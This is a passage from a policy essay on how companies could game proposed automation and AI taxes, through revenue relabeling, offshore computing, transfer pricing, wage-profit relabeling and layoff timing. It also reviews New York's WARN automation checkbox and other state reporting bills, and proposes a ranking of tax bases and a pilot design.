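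This higher-of-two rule is the best protection in any of the current proposals, but companies can still lower their tax by relabeling revenue, because the two rates differ. A company whose customers pay $300 million for AI, with tokens worth the same amount, owes $9 million on its revenue at the starting rate of 3%. If it labels most of that revenue as something else, it still owes 2% of the value of its tokens, or $6 million. Relabeling can therefore cut its tax by up to a third, but would save it nothing if both rates were 3%.

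The easiest way to relabel AI revenue is to bundle AI with another product in one subscription and attribute nearly all of the price to the other product. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by requiring companies to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, and the government would take stock only in the AI part. A company could otherwise shrink the government's stake by issuing new shares, so the bill requires it to hand over half of those as well.

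AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue when one product produces both. Axios points out that a huge range of companies could count as AI companies. A more practical countermeasure is to value the AI from usage records rather than the price list. If the average subscriber uses tokens that would cost $8 a month on the open market, the tax office would count $8 of the monthly subscription as AI revenue. The company could still reduce that figure by offering a weaker model or shorter answers, but customers would notice.

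### Models abroad and models in-house

A tax on computing power or electricity used in the United States would give AI companies a reason to serve American customers from data centers abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would avoid this because it would apply wherever the data centers were. Auditors would need records of the customers' payments and billing addresses. If a foreign seller does not register for the tax, the law can require the business buying the service to pay it, as many countries with value-added taxes already do for imported services.

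Running a model in-house is harder to detect because there is no sale. The Casar bill would tax a company that uses an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs, but a bank that runs one on its own servers could say, for instance, that its purpose is faster service.

An auditor could instead look for invoices for the specialized chips the model needs, since few companies sell them in large numbers. The tax could then apply to any company with more than a certain amount of AI hardware, whatever its purpose. This would be much easier to enforce, but it would tax a hospital that uses its chips to study proteins at the same rate as a bank that uses them to replace clerks.

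### Prices inside a corporate group

When two unrelated companies trade, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. Two companies in the same group have no such conflict, so they can choose the price that produces the lowest tax bill.

Say an American AI company sells services for $100 million, pays wages of $20 million and has no other costs. Its profit is $80 million and its labor share is 20%. The company then transfers the rights to its AI model to an affiliate in a low-tax country, which charges it $70 million a year to use the model. The American company's profit falls to $10 million, its value added falls to $30 million, and its labor share rises to 67%. Its customers still pay $100 million, so a 3% tax on revenue still raises $3 million.

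Profit shifting of this kind is common. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that multinational companies shift 36% of their profits to tax havens. For their size, American multinationals shift twice as much as others. The estimate is based on comparing foreign-owned and local companies in the same country. In several low-tax countries, foreign-owned companies are about ten times as profitable as local ones. Outside the havens, they are less profitable than local companies, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of this work. Local companies earn similar returns in both groups of countries, so the havens do not seem to be unusually good places to do business.

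The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objected to an early version of the study, which put the figure at close to 40%. It argued that the study counts ordinary tax competition between developed countries as tax evasion, and compared this to treating New Yorkers who move to Florida as if they had hidden money in the Cayman Islands. That distinction matters less for choosing a tax base than for deciding whether a company has broken the law, because the profit leaves the country either way. The comparison is also weak, since people who move to Florida really live there, while the unusual profitability of the haven affiliates suggests that much of the profit moved without the work that earned it.

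Profit shifting also distorts the statistics that economists use to study automation. In the 2018 version, Tørsløv and colleagues found that official figures significantly understate the rise in capital's share of corporate income in high-tax countries, because firms report some of their profits in other countries.

To check the price of a license, an auditor would need the contracts between the affiliates and country-by-country accounts for the whole group. Even with these, a unique AI model is hard to value, because no unrelated company has bought the rights to one like it. The better countermeasure is a tax base that does not depend on internal prices, such as sales to customers outside the group. The Casar bill partly does this by counting certain dealings with related companies, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by routing its sales through a sister company.

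### Owners who can call their pay wages or profit

A business owner who also manages the company can often choose whether to take money as wages or profit. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, show how strongly taxes affect this choice.

In 2017, a top-bracket owner of an ordinary American corporation who took $100 of its income as dividends lost $35 to corporate tax and $15.50 to dividend tax, about $50.50 in all. Taking the same $100 as wages cost $43.40 in tax, about $7 less. An S corporation pays no corporate tax itself, and its owner paid $39.60 in income tax on each $100 of profit. Wages there were still taxed at $43.40, so calling the money profit saved $3.80.

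Smith and colleagues followed 183,000 companies that changed from ordinary corporations to S corporations between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the change, wages fell by 2.29% of sales and profits rose by a matching amount. These companies are very unlikely to have all automated in the year they changed their tax status. At a company with $10 million in sales, $5 million in value added and $2.5 million in wages, the change would move $229,000 from wages to profits and lower the labor share from 50% to about 45%.

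The effect was largest in small companies, was still about 1.1% of sales in companies with sales of $10–100 million, and was absent only in the largest. Smith and colleagues calculate that this relabeling lowered the labor share of the whole corporate sector by 0.89 percentage points in 2017. They attribute another 0.79 points to businesses such as law firms and consultancies moving out of the corporate sector and into partnerships. The total decline since 1978 was five points.

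Large companies can also blur the line between labor and capital income by paying employees in stock. If the stock rises in value, tax rules tend to count some of the gain as capital income (Marginal Revolution, *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income*, 2026).

A tax on companies with low labor shares would instead encourage owners to report profit as wages. The measured labor share would rise, and the tax would appear to be working. US law already requires S corporations to pay their owner-managers a "reasonable" wage, but the tax authorities rarely correct the figure. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, owners often choose the wage that lowers their taxes.

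An auditor would need to link each company's payroll to its owners' personal tax returns, as Smith and colleagues did. The law could then assign owner-managers a standard wage based on what similar companies pay hired managers. Taxing wages and profits at the same total rate would remove the incentive to relabel one as the other, but a special tax on low labor shares would bring it back.

### Cutting staff before the count begins

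A legislature could instead tax companies for reducing their payrolls, which avoids the question of how to divide income. But it would have to choose a baseline, and companies could avoid the tax by cutting jobs before the baseline year, so the tax could bring forward the layoffs that legislators wanted to slow. If the law charges $10,000 for every job below a company's 2027 level, an employer that plans to cut 20 jobs in 2028 can save $200,000 by cutting them in 2026.

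The best countermeasure is to set the baseline at a company's average employment over several years that ended before anyone proposed the law. Employers already file regular payroll-tax returns, so the records exist. But an old baseline grows less accurate, and a company that had lost half its customers would owe tax for jobs it cut for reasons other than automation. A rolling average would stay up to date, but each new hire would raise the number of jobs the company had to maintain later, which would discourage hiring.

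Moving staff to an agency also reduces a company's payroll. The tax office would have to follow the employees to their new employer, which it could do with individual payroll records. Work that moved to a contractor abroad would be harder to follow.

### What employers have told New York

The most direct approach is to ask employers why they cut jobs. New York has done this since March 2025 on the form employers must file with the state before a large layoff under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. The form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that checks it must name the technology.

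More than 160 companies had filed layoff notices by May 2026, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported in December that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change.

Companies across the country have been more forthcoming in public. Giella cites a count by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted.

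The two counts cover different places and different layoffs, so the gap between them doesn't prove that anyone lied. Still, if AI or other automation had contributed to layoffs at one in 20 of the New York companies, about eight should have reported it in their notices. An executive may want investors to hear that AI is cutting costs, but has little to gain from telling the labor department that automation replaced workers.

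National Law Review notes that New York added the question to its form without amending the law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer, though the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the checkbox as mandatory. The form also doesn't define "automation" or make clear whether AI has to be the only cause. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the checkbox would accomplish little without clear guidance.

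Many job losses are also too small to require a notice. A mass layoff in New York has to affect at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 employees, according to Gutstein and Uddin. The six label readers at the parcel depot would not count, nor would 12 nurses at a Bronx hospital whose jobs went to AI, according to their union (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). Molly Kinder, who co-chairs a state commission on the future of work, expects that AI could eliminate office jobs one or two at a time (LaMantia, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*, 2026).

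No company checked New York's box to report that automation had caused layoffs, even though no tax depended on the answer. If there were a charge of $10,000 per job, a company that dismissed 100 people and checked the box would pay $1 million.

A better form would require employers to report which tasks the dismissed employees did, who or what does them now, and which company supplied the technology, instead of the reasons for the dismissals. New York's proposed Automation Displacement Protection Act would require employers to file a notice that describes the tasks they plan to automate and names the supplier. An auditor could then compare the notice with the supplier's invoices and the employer's project plans. The bill would allow penalties of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations.

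### Where the reporting bills stand

Other legislatures have gone further than a checkbox, but most of their rules are new or not yet law:

| Measure | Status | What employers would report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect July 2027 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | Whether the layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other new technology |
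| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature; still unsigned in early September 2026 | Jobs and hours lost or added because of AI, and vacancies left unfilled |
| New York Senate Bill 8928 | Introduced January 2026 | AI or automation as a factor in layoffs, under the WARN law itself |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 | Layoffs related to AI |

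California's law doesn't change the penalties or the size of layoff that triggers a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It will therefore miss small cuts, as New York's checkbox does. California must publish a quarterly summary, which should at least show whether a legal duty produces more admissions than a checkbox.

The AI Labor Information Act would collect the most useful data. It would cover publicly traded companies and those with more than 50 employees (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Because it would ask about vacancies, it would capture the common case where a company dismisses nobody but stops replacing people who leave. It would also record jobs that AI created, so researchers could calculate the net change in jobs.

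Enforcement of the New York bill would be mild. A company that misses the reporting deadline would get 90 days to comply, after which the state could waive the penalty, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027. Lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Seyfarth (2026), another law firm, notes that the fate of the session's bills may remain uncertain until the end of December.

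A federal discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte would combine layoff disclosures, voluntary data sharing, and questions about AI on government surveys. The surveys may be more reliable than the disclosures, because a company has less reason to hide its automation in a confidential survey, as long as the tax office never sees the answers.

### Which bases are hardest to game

The table ranks the main candidates from 1 (best) to 9. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above and on how the proposed taxes would work.

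| Base | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to automation | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National labor share, as a trigger only | 1 | 8 | None for a single company |
| Data-center electricity | 2 | 7 | Generate power on site or compute abroad |
| AI revenue, with token value as a backstop | 3 | 5 | Bundle AI with other products |
| Industrial robots on a public register | 4 | 3 | Redesign a machine to fall outside the definition |
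| Fall in payroll from a past baseline | 5 | 2 | Move work to contractors |
| Company profit | 6 | 9 | Pay license fees to an affiliate abroad |
| Company labor share | 7 | 4 | Rent machines instead of owning them |
| Number of tokens, at a flat charge | 8 | 6 | Make each token longer |
| Jobs that employers say AI replaced | 9 | 1 | Give another reason |

Robots and payrolls could reasonably be swapped in the third column. Nearly every robot does work that people could do, but robots are a small part of automation. Payroll can fall because of any kind of machine, but also because a firm loses customers.

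The tax base that tracks automation most closely is the easiest to manipulate because it depends on what happened inside a company and why, which outsiders rarely see. The bases that are hardest to manipulate rely on meters, invoices or national totals, which don't show whose work a machine took over. A tax on AI revenue, with a tax on tokens as a backstop, is the best compromise for raising money, especially if Congress sets the two rates equal. Payroll records are a better starting point for compensating displaced workers, but officials would still have to investigate why the jobs disappeared.

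### What a pilot would have to show

A state could test a tax base before relying on it. It might recruit 1,000 companies and randomly choose half to pay a small charge on the figure they report, while the other half only report it. Auditors would then visit a random sample from both groups and record which tasks machines had taken over.

The auditors' visits would separate false reporting from real changes in behavior. Suppose companies that only report declare ten replaced jobs per 1,000 employees, and companies that also pay the charge declare six. The paying companies may have automated less, or they may have underreported. If auditors find ten in both groups, the paying companies were hiding four. If auditors find six in the paying companies, those companies automated less.

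To justify a permanent tax, the pilot would have to produce these results:

- Two teams of auditors working separately from the same records calculate nearly the same bill.
- Companies that rent their machines owe about as much as similar companies that own them.
- Companies do not cluster just below a threshold once the charge begins.
- Companies where machines took over more tasks owe more than those where machines took over fewer.

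Before it sees the data, the state should decide how large a discrepancy it would accept. It should also run the pilot for several years, because companies take time to respond to a new tax rule. In China, the program's effect on reported research among large companies near the threshold grew from about 16% in 2009 to 25% in 2011.
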